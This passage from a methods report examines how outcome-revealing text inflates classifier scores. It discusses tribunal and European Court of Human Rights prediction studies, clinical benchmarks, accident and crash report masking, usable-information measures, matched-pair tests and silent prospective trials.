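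A net loss of seven claims could easily be chance. Suppose the retrained model got 47 claims wrong that the full model had got right, but corrected 40 others. Chance alone would typically move the difference between those counts by about nine (the square root of 87), which is more than the net loss of seven. If the retrained model had lost seven claims and corrected none, chance would be a poor explanation. Watson and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and readers can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone.

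Two models can have the same total score but succeed on different cases. Xu and Gao report that on another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier each found the error in 82 of 163 runs, but both found it in only 36. Anyone comparing a model before and after removing the revealing text should therefore report how many cases it newly gets right and how many it newly gets wrong, separately for leaky and clean cases.

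### What the flagged phrases show

Watson and colleagues conclude that their models use revealing phrases when these are available. The best evidence is the leakage gap together with the drop in performance when the phrases are removed at test time. Deletion distorts the input less here than it did with Hooker and colleagues' photographs, because a short summary already lacks most of the 5,000 phrases. The drop was small, though, so the model depended only slightly on these particular phrases.

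Watson and colleagues stress that the flagged phrases alone, only 4% of all phrases, give a score of 56.07, close to the full model's. This shows only that the flagged phrases are sufficient. The score would mean more next to that of a model trained on 200 equally common unflagged phrases, because if that model scored 54, there would be nothing special about the flagged ones.

The comparison with the law students doesn't settle this either. They had about a minute and a half for each claim and no examples to learn from. The model had 32,030 labeled claims to learn from, so it could beat the students just by learning how often each kind of claim succeeds.

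It is also uncertain how many of the 200 phrases are leaks. The law professor and the PhD candidate reviewed a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers, and agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. The sample contained ten phrases from each of DeepSeek's three categories (explicit leak, implicit leak and no leak), so DeepSeek had counted 20 of the 30 as leaks. A reviewer who called every phrase a leak would therefore have matched DeepSeek on 67%.

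As noted earlier, the phrase "unauthorised deduction from" may only name a type of claim. The wording of the law supports this, since section 13 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, in the part on protection of wages, gives workers the "right not to suffer unauthorised deductions".

A rough calculation suggests that this phrase is not an isolated case. Suppose a model classified all 289 marked claims correctly but had no information about the others and answered "loss" for each. Its macro-F1 would be 51.2 if wins, losses and other results were as common among the marked claims and in the test set as in the whole collection. The model trained on flagged phrases scored 56.07, so unless the marked claims have an unusual mix of results, the phrases must also help with claims that both students considered clean. They might hint at the outcome in ways the students did not mark, or name types of claim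 that often succeed.

### Does legitimate signal remain?

Watson and colleagues interpret the score of 61.62 after retraining more hopefully. They argue that models can still extract genuine legal signals once the shortcuts are removed, so researchers can use finished judgments if they audit them first. The score is consistent with their argument, but it would also be high if the flagged list had missed many of the cues.

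Watson and colleagues argue that their test needs good coverage of the strong cues more than it needs a perfectly accurate list. The 30-phrase check cannot establish good coverage, because it included only ten of the 4,800 unflagged phrases. If 5% of the unflagged phrases are leaks, there are 240 leaks missing from the list, which is more than the number of phrases flagged.

Overlapping phrases make this more likely. "The claimant failed to establish discrimination" contains four three-word phrases:

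- "the claimant failed"
- "claimant failed to"
- "failed to establish"
- "to establish discrimination"

The audit flagged phrases one at a time. Removing only "claimant failed to" would still let a model recognise the same sentence from three other phrases, provided they are among the 5,000 it uses.

Xu and Gao ran into the same difficulty with a simple classifier that read each step of a run separately. It could not compare steps, yet it found the faulty step in all 311 runs. The faulty steps often contained phrases such as "repetitive loop", but when Xu and Gao deleted these recurring phrases, the classifier still found 98.4% of the errors. Its largest weights were on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now", which few people would list as giveaways. Someone who knew only that the score stayed high after the deletion might have concluded that the classifier was doing the intended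 task.

In a court summary, the remaining cues could include the choice of facts, as with the missing face shield, and no list of phrases would capture that choice.

Measuring the retrained model's leakage gap would be a useful next step. If removing the 200 phrases eliminated the leak, the model should do about as well on the 289 marked claims as on the 839 clean ones. A remaining gap would suggest that the list missed some cues. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that the leak was gone, since the students may have overlooked the same implicit cues as DeepSeek. Testing on documents from before the decision, as researchers have done for the European Court of Human Rights, would not depend on anyone's list.

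### Measuring the leak in bits

Macro-F1 takes account only of a model's final answers. If revealing text raises the probability of the correct outcome from 55% to 99%, the answer may stay the same and the score won't change. Usable information, a measure that Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply to text datasets, does register such a change. It is the amount by which an input reduces a model's uncertainty about the label:

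*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

*Y* is the outcome, *X* is the text and V is a family of models, such as all the versions of BERT that training could produce. *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest cross-entropy, as defined at the start of the report, that any model in V can achieve. It is measured in bits, as the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct outcome. *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) is the same quantity for a model that receives an empty text and can learn only how common each outcome is.

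The choice of model family matters because a text can contain information that some models can't use. Encrypting a report, for example, preserves all its information in the classical sense, since someone with the key could recover it, but a text classifier could no longer use it.

To measure what revealing text contributes, a builder needs the amount it adds to the rest of the narrative. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the formula for this. With *R* for the revealing text and *N* for the rest of the narrative, it is

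*I*<sub>V</sub>(*R* → *Y* | *N*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *N*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *N*, *R*)

The builder trains one model on narratives without the revealing text and another of the same type on full narratives. The estimate is the difference between their average −log₂ *p* on held-out cases. The following figures are invented, for an archive in which half the accidents are severe.

| Input | Average −log₂ *p* | Usable information |
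|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Rest of the narrative | 0.75 | 0.25 bits |
| Revealing text | 0.20 | 0.80 bits |
| Full narrative | 0.15 | 0.85 bits |

The revealing text adds 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 bits to the rest of the narrative, while the rest adds only 0.05 bits to the revealing text. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.80 would give 0.55, which is neither of these amounts, because the two inputs share some information.

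Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a similar test on online posts that people had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full posts held 0.724 bits of information that BERT could use. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds of the total. Those words added 0.482 bits beyond a rating of each post as positive, neutral or negative, so very little of their information came from the general tone.

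The same calculation works for a single case. If a model trained on full reports gives the grinder accident a 98% chance of severe injury, and a model trained on opening sentences gives it 10%, the rest of the report added log₂(0.98/0.10), or about 3.3 bits. Reviewers could sort an archive by this number to decide which reports to read first.

The measure compares separately trained models, so, like the retraining test, it describes the data and cannot show what any one model relies on. It also counts information from any cue missing from the builder's list as coming from the rest of the narrative. Overtraining can distort it too. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten rounds, accuracy fell only slightly from its peak, but the estimated information fell to its lowest point because the models had come to assign lower probability to the correct labels.

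For the tribunal claims, Watson and colleagues have already trained one model with the 200 flagged phrases and another without them. Their best model was a support vector machine, which produces scores instead of probabilities, so they would first have to convert the scores to probabilities or switch to logistic regression. The difference between the two models' average −log₂ *p* over the 1,128 test claims would then estimate how many bits the phrases add.

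## Evaluating on text written before the outcome

The tests above require someone to find the revealing text first, so a missed cue can distort the result. A stronger evaluation uses two descriptions of each case, one written before the outcome and one after it. The researcher trains one model on the earlier descriptions and another of the same kind on the later ones, then tests both on the same held-out cases. The researcher does not have to decide which phrases are leaks, because the author of the earlier text could not have known the outcome.

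### Two documents for each case

The European Court of Human Rights is one of the few institutions that publish both kinds of document, though only for some of its cases. It sends about 15% to 20% of applications to the government concerned, along with questions and a summary of the applicant's account of the facts. The Court publishes the summary and questions as a "communicated case", often years before its final judgment. The judgment has its own facts section, which the Court compiles after investigating.

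Medvedeva and colleagues matched the two documents by application number so they could train and test both models on the same cases. They labeled a case "violation" if the Court found that the state had violated at least one article of the human rights convention. They labeled all other cases "no violation", including applications the Court had rejected on their merits. For each test year from 2016 to 2020, they trained the models on cases decided in earlier years. The training sets grew from 640 cases to 2,264, and the test sets had 447 to 540.

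They compared three models. The support vector machine used phrases of up to five words from the whole text. H-BERT used the start of each of the first eight facts and combined them. LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal documents, used only about the first 500 words or word pieces. The table gives macro-F1 for each model.

| Test year | SVM, communicated | SVM, judgment | H-BERT, communicated | H-BERT, judgment | LEGAL-BERT, communicated | LEGAL-BERT, judgment |
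|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 2017 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 2018 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 2019 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2020 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model scored higher on judgments than on communicated cases, by between 0.11 and 0.30. In 2019 the scores were 0.79 to 0.92 on judgments and 0.60 to 0.65 on communicated cases. With 540 test cases, chance would typically move a score by only about 0.02. The forecasts from communicated cases were 61% to 67% accurate in 2019, not much better than the 58% a program would have achieved by always answering "violation".

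Results on the judgments were also a poor guide to which model to use. In 2019, H-BERT beat the support vector machine by 0.13 on judgments but did slightly worse than it on communicated cases.

In 2020 the difference almost disappeared, because the scores on judgments fell sharply while the forecasting scores fell only slightly. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a cause and found none. The length, vocabulary and format of the judgments had not changed, and the mix of countries was the same. The Court had adopted no new policies and judged only 4% fewer cases.

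Their results by class do show where the models failed. On the 2020 judgments, the three models correctly identified 90% to 93% of the cases without a violation but only 38% to 46% of the violations. On the 2019 judgments, they had identified 68% to 93% of the violations. Some wording that used to accompany violations may have become rarer, which would be typical of a shortcut, but a fault in extracting the text could have the same effect. Either way, a researcher who had tested only on the 2020 judgments would have concluded that the choice of document made no difference.

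### Leakage removed or information missing

The lower scores on communicated cases may reflect missing information as well as missing hints, so the drop can't be read as the size of the leak. The earlier document gives only the applicant's side. If the government later showed that a prisoner had refused medical treatment, the facts section could include this, and it would be a legitimate reason to expect no violation. Watson and colleagues also say that missing information may have lowered the scores in the experiment.

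Medvedeva and colleagues tested one part of this explanation, the amount of text. The facts sections averaged about 2,000 words and the communicated cases about 1,800. They cut facts from the middle of each judgment until it was about as long as the earlier document, then reran the support vector machine. It scored 0.77 for 2018, 0.83 for 2019 and 0.61 for 2020, compared with 0.78, 0.79 and 0.62 on the full facts. They take this as a sign that the final ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts.

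The control rules out length, but a shortened judgment still contains the government's side. Two texts of equal length can also differ greatly in how useful their facts are. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) shows this with medical cases that a language model had to diagnose. When the model asked for information step by step, it had obtained 2.09 facts on average after three requests and was right in 33.1% of 181 cases. In a second setup, it first saw the complete case without the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts. When given only as many of these as it had obtained by asking, it was right in 63.0% of cases. A judge who selects facts after hearing both sides could similarly make a text much more informative at the same length, even without hinting at the verdict.

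Medvedeva and colleagues also point out that the forecasting models had higher F1 on violations than on other cases, as one would expect if the input favors the applicant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because F1 tends to be higher for the more common class. In 2019, H-BERT had an F1 of 0.67 on violations and 0.61 on other cases, but it correctly identified 63% of the violations and 67% of the other cases.

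A third text would help to separate the two causes. After the Court communicates a case and before it decides, the government replies in writing. Adding that reply to the communicated case would give the model both sides without hindsight. The scores below are invented.

| Text | When written | Whose account | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicated case | Before the decision | Applicant's | 0.65 |
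| Communicated case and government's reply | Before the decision | Both sides' | 0.74 |
| Facts section of the judgment | After the decision | Both sides' | 0.80 |

Here the government's side would account for 0.09 of the drop and hindsight for at most 0.06, since some of that 0.06 may come from facts that the Court's investigation turned up and neither party mentioned. To remove that difference as well, a researcher could adapt von der Beck's experiment by having lawyers write facts sections from the same complete file. The main obstacle to either version is that researchers rarely get the parties' filings.

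### The same design in a hospital

Developers often test diagnostic AI systems on case descriptions taken from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) compared descriptions of the same emergency patients from MIMIC-IV. They rebuilt what was known on arrival from the patient's earlier medical history and the triage record, which holds the main complaint and vital signs. Four language models then ranked 50 groups of diagnoses for each of 1,053 admissions.

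The models' first choice was right in 25.4% of cases when they read the arrival version, 39.7% when they read a summary written in the style of an existing benchmark, and 45.3% when they read the history in the discharge summary. Zhu and colleagues then set a criterion for successful replication and repeated the test on 1,091 other patients. The figures were 25.0%, 36.2% and 43.1%, which met the criterion.

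They also checked two simpler explanations. Rewriting the arrival version as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so the format explains little. Deleting diagnosis names from every version changed the differences only slightly, from 14.2 and 19.8 points to 14.8 and 20.3. Some of the most predictive remaining words named symptoms closely tied to one diagnosis, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut.

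This comparison has the same confound as the European Court one. MIMIC-IV has no note of what the patient told the emergency doctor on arrival, so a patient may have mentioned black stools at once without the arrival version showing it. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the difference an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. Their arrival version also contains some text written after the outcome, because they had to take the medical history from the discharge summary. That probably matters little, since the models did about as well (25.2%) with only the patient's sex and main complaint.

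### Why a split by date does not help

Medvedeva and colleagues trained on older cases and tested on newer ones in both conditions, and the models still scored up to 0.92 on judgments. Splitting by date keeps the model from training on documents later than those it is tested on, and shows whether patterns last. It doesn't change what the test documents contain, and newer accident reports include their outcomes too.

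Facts sections from any year, including newer ones, can also reveal a verdict that they never state. *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights* (2024) acknowledges that the Court typically finalises its statement of facts only once the outcome is known. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) describes how the outcome could affect the text. The Court may highlight the authorities' failures when it decides against a state and their efforts when it decides for the state.

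The split is useful together with restrictions on the text itself. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, forecast 102,721 American civil cases after every filing, 835,190 documents in all. They applied three rules:

- The model sees nothing filed on or after the date of the final disposition.
- Comparisons with similar cases, and the past records of judges and law firms, use only cases that ended before the current one began.
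- The earliest 80% of cases are for training and the latest 20% for testing, with no case in both.

The model had to predict whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was right for 61% of the test documents, while always answering "settlement" would have been right for 45%. A split by date does not enforce the first rule. A letter telling the court that the parties have nearly settled could still pass all three rules. It would be legitimate input for a forecast made that day, but the parties would learn nothing new from the forecast.

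Lera and colleagues also found that, among cases of the same final length, forecasts did not become more certain as filings accumulated. If the same were true at the European Court in Strasbourg, the government's reply might add little, and more of the drop there would be due to leakage. This is only a hint, because the courts differ, the model saw a heavily compressed version of each record, and a more complete record could make a forecast more accurate without making it more certain.

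### Predicting the facts first

A litigant who wants a forecast has evidence, such as contracts and messages, but doesn't yet have the judge's findings of fact. In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2025) split the forecast into two steps. A language model first reads the plaintiff's claims and both sides' evidence and predicts which facts the court will establish. It then predicts the judgment from the claims, the evidence and the predicted facts.

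The test used 657 Chinese civil cases, such as disputes over rent, unpaid wages and inheritance. For each claim, the model predicted whether the court would support it fully, partly or not at all. The table gives accuracy in percent for the four general-purpose models.

| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and predicted facts | Court's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
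| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.2 |
| Average | 46.7 | 48.2 | 50.5 |

Liu and colleagues report that predicting the facts first closed 38.5% of the accuracy gap between predictions from evidence and predictions from court facts. The gap was only 3.7 percentage points, so the gain was 1.4 points, or about 23 of the 1,630 claims. Two models specialised in law did worse with the extra step, though Liu and colleagues consider these models' scores close to random guessing. The order of the evidence had a larger effect. In cases where both sides had submitted evidence, GPT-4o judged 48.8% of claims correctly when the defendant's evidence came last and 42.2% when the plaintiff's did.

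The evidence-only condition is also not a true forecast, because Liu and colleagues took the lists of evidence from the final judgments. Each item appears as the judgment describes it, including what it was meant to prove. A judge who had decided that a tenant owed rent might describe the lease more fully than the tenant's messages. The evidence descriptions and the court facts were therefore both written after the decision, so the small gap between their results does not show that hindsight has little effect. The two-step method could work just as well on evidence that the parties typed in before the trial.

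### Reports in which nobody was hurt

Many archives contain no documents written before the outcome. A safety agency, for example, may hold thousands of accident reports but no job plans. One substitute is to test the model on reports of hazards or near misses, whose authors had no injury to describe.

In *Using Multi-class Classifiers to Predict Injuries and Identify Leading Indicators*, Dinesh, Brown and colleagues trained four models on 50,000 rows of American mine accident data. The models predicted which part of the body was injured, choosing from six parts and "other". On 5,000 further accident reports, F1 was between 0.85 and 0.90. The researchers then tested the models on 500 "safety interaction" reports from a mining company. These one- or two-sentence reports describe something a person observed, such as a manhole cover left ajar, but no injury. Three safety experts marked which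 parts of the body could have been hurt. F1, averaged over the experts, fell to between 0.43 and 0.55.

Losing words such as "eye" and "knee" probably explains part of this drop, but the test also differed in other ways. The new reports were less formal, and the labels were experts' opinions, since nobody can know which injury would have followed. When Dinesh and colleagues scored each expert against the other two, F1 was only 0.48 to 0.57. Even a good model could hardly score higher against the same labels.

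Dinesh and colleagues conclude that three of the models did 81% to 97% as well as the experts. For that comparison, each model named four of the seven categories for every report. The three models scored 0.46 to 0.47, and BERT scored 0.23. Based on how many labels the experts gave, naming four categories at random would score about 0.34. So the three better models had learned something that carried over to reports without injuries, but much less than we would expect from their scores on accident reports.

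For severity, a builder would need experts to rate how bad each incident could have been. The builder would also need to edit the narratives, because near-miss reports often end with a statement that nobody was hurt. A model that relies on outcome descriptions would treat that statement as evidence of a minor case, even if a grinding disc had narrowly missed a man's face.

### Matched pairs

A builder can also write the missing test cases as matched pairs. Each pair is two versions of one report that differ only in the circumstances or only in the outcome. The predictions below are invented probabilities of severe injury.

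| Version of the grinder report | Model that relies on circumstances | Model that relies on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original: no face shield, and he lost the sight in the eye | 10% | 98% |
| Outcome changed: no face shield, but the fragments hit a wall and he finished the cut | 10% | 2% |
| Circumstances changed: he wore a face shield, but still lost the sight in the eye | 4% | 98% |

Comparing the first two rows tests for leakage, like the swapped endings described earlier, and only the forecaster gives the same answer to both. Comparing the first and third rows tests whether the model uses the circumstances at all. If face shields prevent severe injuries, the forecaster's answer should fall, but nobody can say in advance exactly how much. A model that uses both the circumstances and the outcome description will change its answer in both comparisons, so the builder should report the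 average size of each change over many reports.

Accuracy would be the wrong score for the first pair because one version ends in a severe injury and the other in none. A forecaster that gives both the same answer must get one wrong, while the model that reads outcomes gets both right.

The edit has to change everything that follows from the outcome. If the builder changes only the last sentence to "He kept his sight", the text still mentions the ambulance, and a model that relies on that detail will hardly change its answer. The new version also has to be plausible. A man losing an eye behind a face shield is unusual, which may affect the model's answer. The builder might therefore write that the shield was cracked, though this changes a second circumstance.

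When a model outputs text instead of a probability, whoever compares the outputs should not know which version produced which. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) applies this to summaries of paired hospital charts, where only one chart in each pair contains an unconfirmed diagnosis. It also puts the two summaries in random order.

Matched pairs can't detect facts chosen in hindsight. A model would produce the same 4% for the third version whether it lowered its answer because shields help or because safety officers mention a missing shield mainly after eye injuries.

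### People with the same input

Human readers can help estimate roughly how predictable an outcome is from a text. In both the tribunal study and the human rights study by Mumford and colleagues, people read the same restricted text as a classifier. If experts do little better than guessing and the model scores 0.90, the builder should look for cues that people overlook. The students in the tribunal study saw no labeled examples, and showing readers a few hundred first would make the comparison fairer.

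It also helps to have two groups of people predict severity, one from the full narrative and one from only the opening sentences. If the first group does far better, the later sentences reveal the outcome to human readers. If the later sentences improve the model's predictions much more than people's, the model is probably using cues that the readers missed.

### Silent prospective trials

The most direct test is a silent prospective trial, in which the model makes predictions on live cases in its intended setting, but nobody who handles the cases sees the predictions. At the grinder site, the builder would freeze the model, have it read each job plan at 09:00 and store its prediction with a timestamp. Months later, someone who has not seen the predictions would record how severe each accident was. The outcome cannot leak into the input because it has not happened when the model reads the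 plan.

The predictions have to stay hidden from anyone who could act on them, because they might prevent the injury that was predicted. If a foreman reads "high risk" and gives a worker a face shield, a fragment that would have injured him does no harm, and the correct warning is counted as a false alarm.

Such trials are slow when the outcome is rare. The foreman's model predicts how severe an accident would be, so its predictions can be checked only on jobs that end in an accident. With 50 jobs a day and one accident per 1,000 jobs, a site has an accident every 20 working days and would need about eight years to collect 100. Ten similar sites could collect 100 in less than a year.

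Prospective evaluations are uncommon. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of 46 papers on language processing in emergency departments, found one with a prospective design and none that reported using a system in routine emergency department work.

A website run by Medvedeva and other researchers comes close to such a trial in law. *JURI SAYS*, a review by the computational law project COHUBICOL, reports that the site retrains its model every month on past cases and predicts the Court's newest decisions from communicated cases. Its accuracy varies considerably from month to month. The site publishes each prediction only after the judgment is out, so outsiders can't confirm that the prediction came first. Depositing the predictions in a dated public archive before the judgment would prove when they were made, but would also let the parties see them. Encrypting the deposited file and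 releasing the key after the judgment would avoid both problems.

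## Removing outcome-revealing text from the data

Someone building a classifier from only finished reports can remove the text that reveals the outcome, which brings the reports closer to what the foreman would know beforehand. This cleaning can miss some revealing text, or it can remove circumstances that someone could have seen before the outcome. Missed text raises the test score and lost circumstances lower it, so anyone who judges the cleaning by the score will tend to remove too little.

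### Usable and leaking parts

Estimating causal effects from text raises a closely related problem. Suppose an economist wants to know how International Monetary Fund loan programmes affect child mortality. Countries that take the loans may already be in trouble, so she has to adjust for their earlier situation, and policy documents may be her best record of it. But those documents often mention the loan programme too. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022) call this treatment leakage in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, where "treatment" means the factor whose effect is being studied.

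One remedy is to split each document into a part that describes the background and a part that the treatment produced, and to use only the background part. This requires that the two parts don't overlap, a condition called separability. A test of the idea used artificial documents written by the language model GPT-2, for which it was known which paragraphs reflected the treatment and that the true effect was 5.

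| Text used for the adjustment | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| None | −2.3 |
| Full documents | −7.0 |
| Documents with too much removed | −2.9 |
| Documents with only the treatment paragraphs removed | 3.5 |

The leaky documents gave a much worse estimate than using no documents, and the overcleaned documents gave a slightly worse estimate than using none. Removing exactly the outcome-revealing text gave a much more accurate estimate, but it required knowing where every paragraph came from, which nobody knows for real reports.

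In an accident report, the outcome takes the place of the treatment. The sentence about the pipe belongs to the usable part and the sentence about the lost sight to the leaking part. The sentence about the face shield is harder to place because it describes the time before the accident but may have been included only because of the injury. Daoud and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when a treatment affects the tone of a whole document, because no division of the text would then separate the two parts.

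### Four ways to clean one report

The table applies the main methods to the grinder accident, for a classifier that has to warn the foreman.

| Method | What it removes | Revealing text that can remain | Useful text that can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the title | "Eye injury, grinder, Bay 4" | The whole narrative | The location |
| Cutting at the event | Everything from "The disc shattered" onwards | An opening sentence that sums up the accident | Circumstances told later |
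| Masking three words | "Ambulance", "hospital" and "sight" | The fragment in the eye, and the context of the masked words | The same words in harmless uses |
| Keeping only passages about circumstances | The last four sentences | Facts chosen in hindsight | Circumstances told in the same passage as the injury |

Dropping a field is the most reliable method because it removes everything in the field. It suits titles, codes and anything else that people fill in after the event. The builder should also check the remaining coded fields. The Texas crash study by Chhetri and colleagues, for instance, left out injury counts and severity but kept a field for whether anyone was thrown from the vehicle. Keeping that field is reasonable for classifying crashes that have already happened, but nobody could know its value before a journey.

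Cutting works well on the grinder report because the report tells the story in order. Many reports don't. Suppose the safety officer had written:

> A worker lost the sight in his left eye when a grinder disc shattered. He had been cutting a pipe above head height without a face shield.

A program that cuts the report at the word "shattered" would keep the description of the injury and delete the circumstances. Cutting at the start of that sentence would leave no text.

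Masking can reach cues anywhere in the text, and it leaves most of the wording in place. With the three words masked, the original report reads:

> A worker was cutting a steel pipe above head height with an angle grinder. He was not wearing a face shield. The disc shattered and a fragment struck his left eye. An \_\_\_\_ took him to \_\_\_\_. He lost the \_\_\_\_ in the eye.

Most readers could fill in all three blanks. A longer word list would help, but someone has to write it, and it would still miss unusual phrasing. A language model could also rewrite the report, but that has its own risks.

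### Labelling passages by role

Keeping only the circumstances requires someone, or some program, to decide what each passage does in the story. Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, trained models to make this decision for French accident reports. They divided each report into short passages, and two experts gave every passage one of four roles:

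- **Work situation**, such as the task, the place and the equipment.
- **Unfavourable condition**, if the report explicitly describes something as defective, unsuitable or unprotected.
- **Accident event**, including contact with a part of the body when the passage mentions no injury.
- **Consequence**, such as an injury, a hospital stay or a death.

In the grinder report, the pipe is part of the work situation and the missing face shield is an unfavourable condition. The disc shattering and the fragment striking the eye are events, and the last two sentences describe consequences. The foreman's classifier would keep only the text about the work situation and the unfavourable condition, while the dispatcher's could also keep the text about the events.

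A passage's role does not depend on its position in the report. In one construction report that Yapi and colleagues use as an example, the description of a fault in an anchoring system comes only after the description of the anchor giving way. Selecting passages by role would keep the description of the fault, which would be lost if everything from the event onward were cut.

They trained the models on construction reports from EPICEA, a French national database of workplace accidents, and tested them, without further training, on two other sectors and on reports from an industrial cleaning company. The table gives balanced accuracy, the share of passages labelled correctly in each role, averaged over the four roles. The word-based model is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features. The neural model is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the role labels.

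| Reports | Narratives | Passages | Word-based model | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, held-out reports | 6,040 | 42,244 | 83.9% | 91.9% |
| Metallurgy | 3,212 | 22,456 | 78.3% | 88.4% |
| Chemistry and plastics | 838 | 6,157 | 76.7% | 87.0% |
| Cleaning company | 5,669 | 9,539 | 70.1% | 81.8% |

The experts agreed on 89% to 94% of passages before discussing their differences, so some of the models' errors are on passages that are hard for anyone to label.

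Mistakes matter more for cleaning when they change whether a passage is kept. In the EPICEA reports, the experts disagreed most often over whether a circumstance was neutral or unfavourable, and the foreman's classifier would keep the passage either way. In the company's reports, 411 of the 609 disagreements were between event and consequence. These wouldn't affect the foreman's classifier, which drops both, but they would affect the dispatcher's.

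A builder needs to know what share of event and consequence passages the model mistakes for circumstances, which balanced accuracy doesn't show. Even a small share adds up over a report. If the model wrongly keeps 5% of these passages and its errors are independent, it has a 19% chance of keeping at least one in a report that contains four (1 − 0.95⁴).

When a passage has more than one role, the experts' rules give priority to consequence, then event, then unfavourable condition. "He lost the sight in the eye because he had no face shield" therefore counts as a consequence, and deleting it also removes the fact that he had no face shield. The rule is a cautious way to prevent leaks, but it removes some precursors. Splitting such sentences before labelling them would keep those precursors in the data.

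Removing outcome-revealing text affects short reports the most. The cleaning company's reports average fewer than two passages each, mostly about events and consequences, so many would have little or nothing left. A builder should count the empty reports separately for severe and minor accidents. If one group has many more of them, the classifier can learn to predict the outcome from whether a report is empty.

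Yapi and colleagues developed the labels to help safety specialists code and compare accidents. They didn't train an outcome classifier on the circumstances alone, so they didn't test how this kind of cleaning affects leakage in their data.

### Masking the Texas crash reports

Chhetri and colleagues compared an outcome classifier before and after cleaning the data. They used 4,781 police reports of crashes in Texas from 2017 to 2025 in which someone involved reportedly had dementia or a similar condition. The models classified each crash as no injury, minor or moderate injury, or severe injury or death. Of the 718 test crashes, 73 were in the severe group.

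They masked 22 expressions chosen in advance, plus up to 75 phrases from the reports themselves. A phrase of one to three words qualified if it met three conditions:

- It occurred in at least five reports.
- It contained a word stem related to severity or to the emergency response.
- Its smoothed log-odds ratio, comparing one severity class with the other two, was at least 2.5 in either direction.

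This found "university hospital" and "for possible injuries", which the 22 expressions would have missed. The program replaced longer phrases first, because masking "hospital" first would break up "taken to hospital" and leave "taken to" in the text.

The thresholds are strict. A log-odds ratio of 2.5 means that the odds of finding the phrase are about 12 times as high in one group as in the other. In the invented archive from earlier, "taken to hospital" scored 2.31, so this rule would not select it. "Gate 6" scored 2.57 by chance and would pass the tests of frequency and strength, so only the word-stem condition would keep it off the list. That condition would probably also leave "went back to work" in the text, despite its score of −3.46.

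The text-only model was a logistic regression on words and two-word phrases. The table compares its results on the full and the masked reports.

| Measure | Full text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.588 | 0.585 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.516 | 0.502 |
| Recall of severe crashes | 0.329 | 0.274 |
| Precision for severe crashes | 0.282 | 0.235 |

With masking, the model correctly identified 20 of the 73 severe crashes, down from 24 without it. Based on the precision figures, both models flagged about 85 crashes as severe, so the drop in recall did not come from flagging fewer crashes.

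### What so small a drop can mean

The drop in recall could be due to chance. Each severe crash accounts for 1.4 percentage points of recall. In the case most favorable to a real effect, the masked model missed four severe crashes that the full model had found and found no new ones. If masking had no effect, four differences would all fall on the same side one time in eight. The evidence is weaker if the masked model also found some severe crashes that the full model had missed. Chhetri and colleagues give no confidence interval for the drop. Two models that combined the text with coded fields also found fewer severe crashes after masking (32 instead of 36, and 28 instead of 31), but they add little independent evidence because they were tested on the same crashes and used the same narratives.

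The text may also have revealed little about severity to begin with. If most severe reports contained phrases such as "pronounced dead" or "taken to hospital", the model should have found more than a third of them. One of the construction models described earlier found nearly every eye injury from such wording. Texas officers record severity in a separate field and may see no need to repeat it in the text. The model may also have performed poorly partly because it ignored common English words. Standard lists of such words usually include "no" and "not", and without them a model can't distinguish "not injured" from "injured".

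Another possibility is that the cues remained after masking. Chhetri and colleagues call their masked text "leakage-controlled" but do not assume it is free of leaks. They note that the model gave some minor crashes a high probability of being severe because the remaining language about the response resembled that of severe cases. If so, the model was still using response language.

They conclude that the narratives also contain real information about how the crash unfolded. The model using masked text scored higher than the best model using only coded fields, which had a macro-F1 of 0.452. This shows that the text adds information, but that information could come from a description of a head-on collision or from a leftover mention of a helicopter. The tribunal study had the same ambiguity, since retraining without the flagged phrases lowered performance so little. Training a model on the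 masked phrases alone would show how much outcome information the list captured. Asking people to mark the cues that remain in a sample of masked reports would show how much it missed.

### Statutes named in the text

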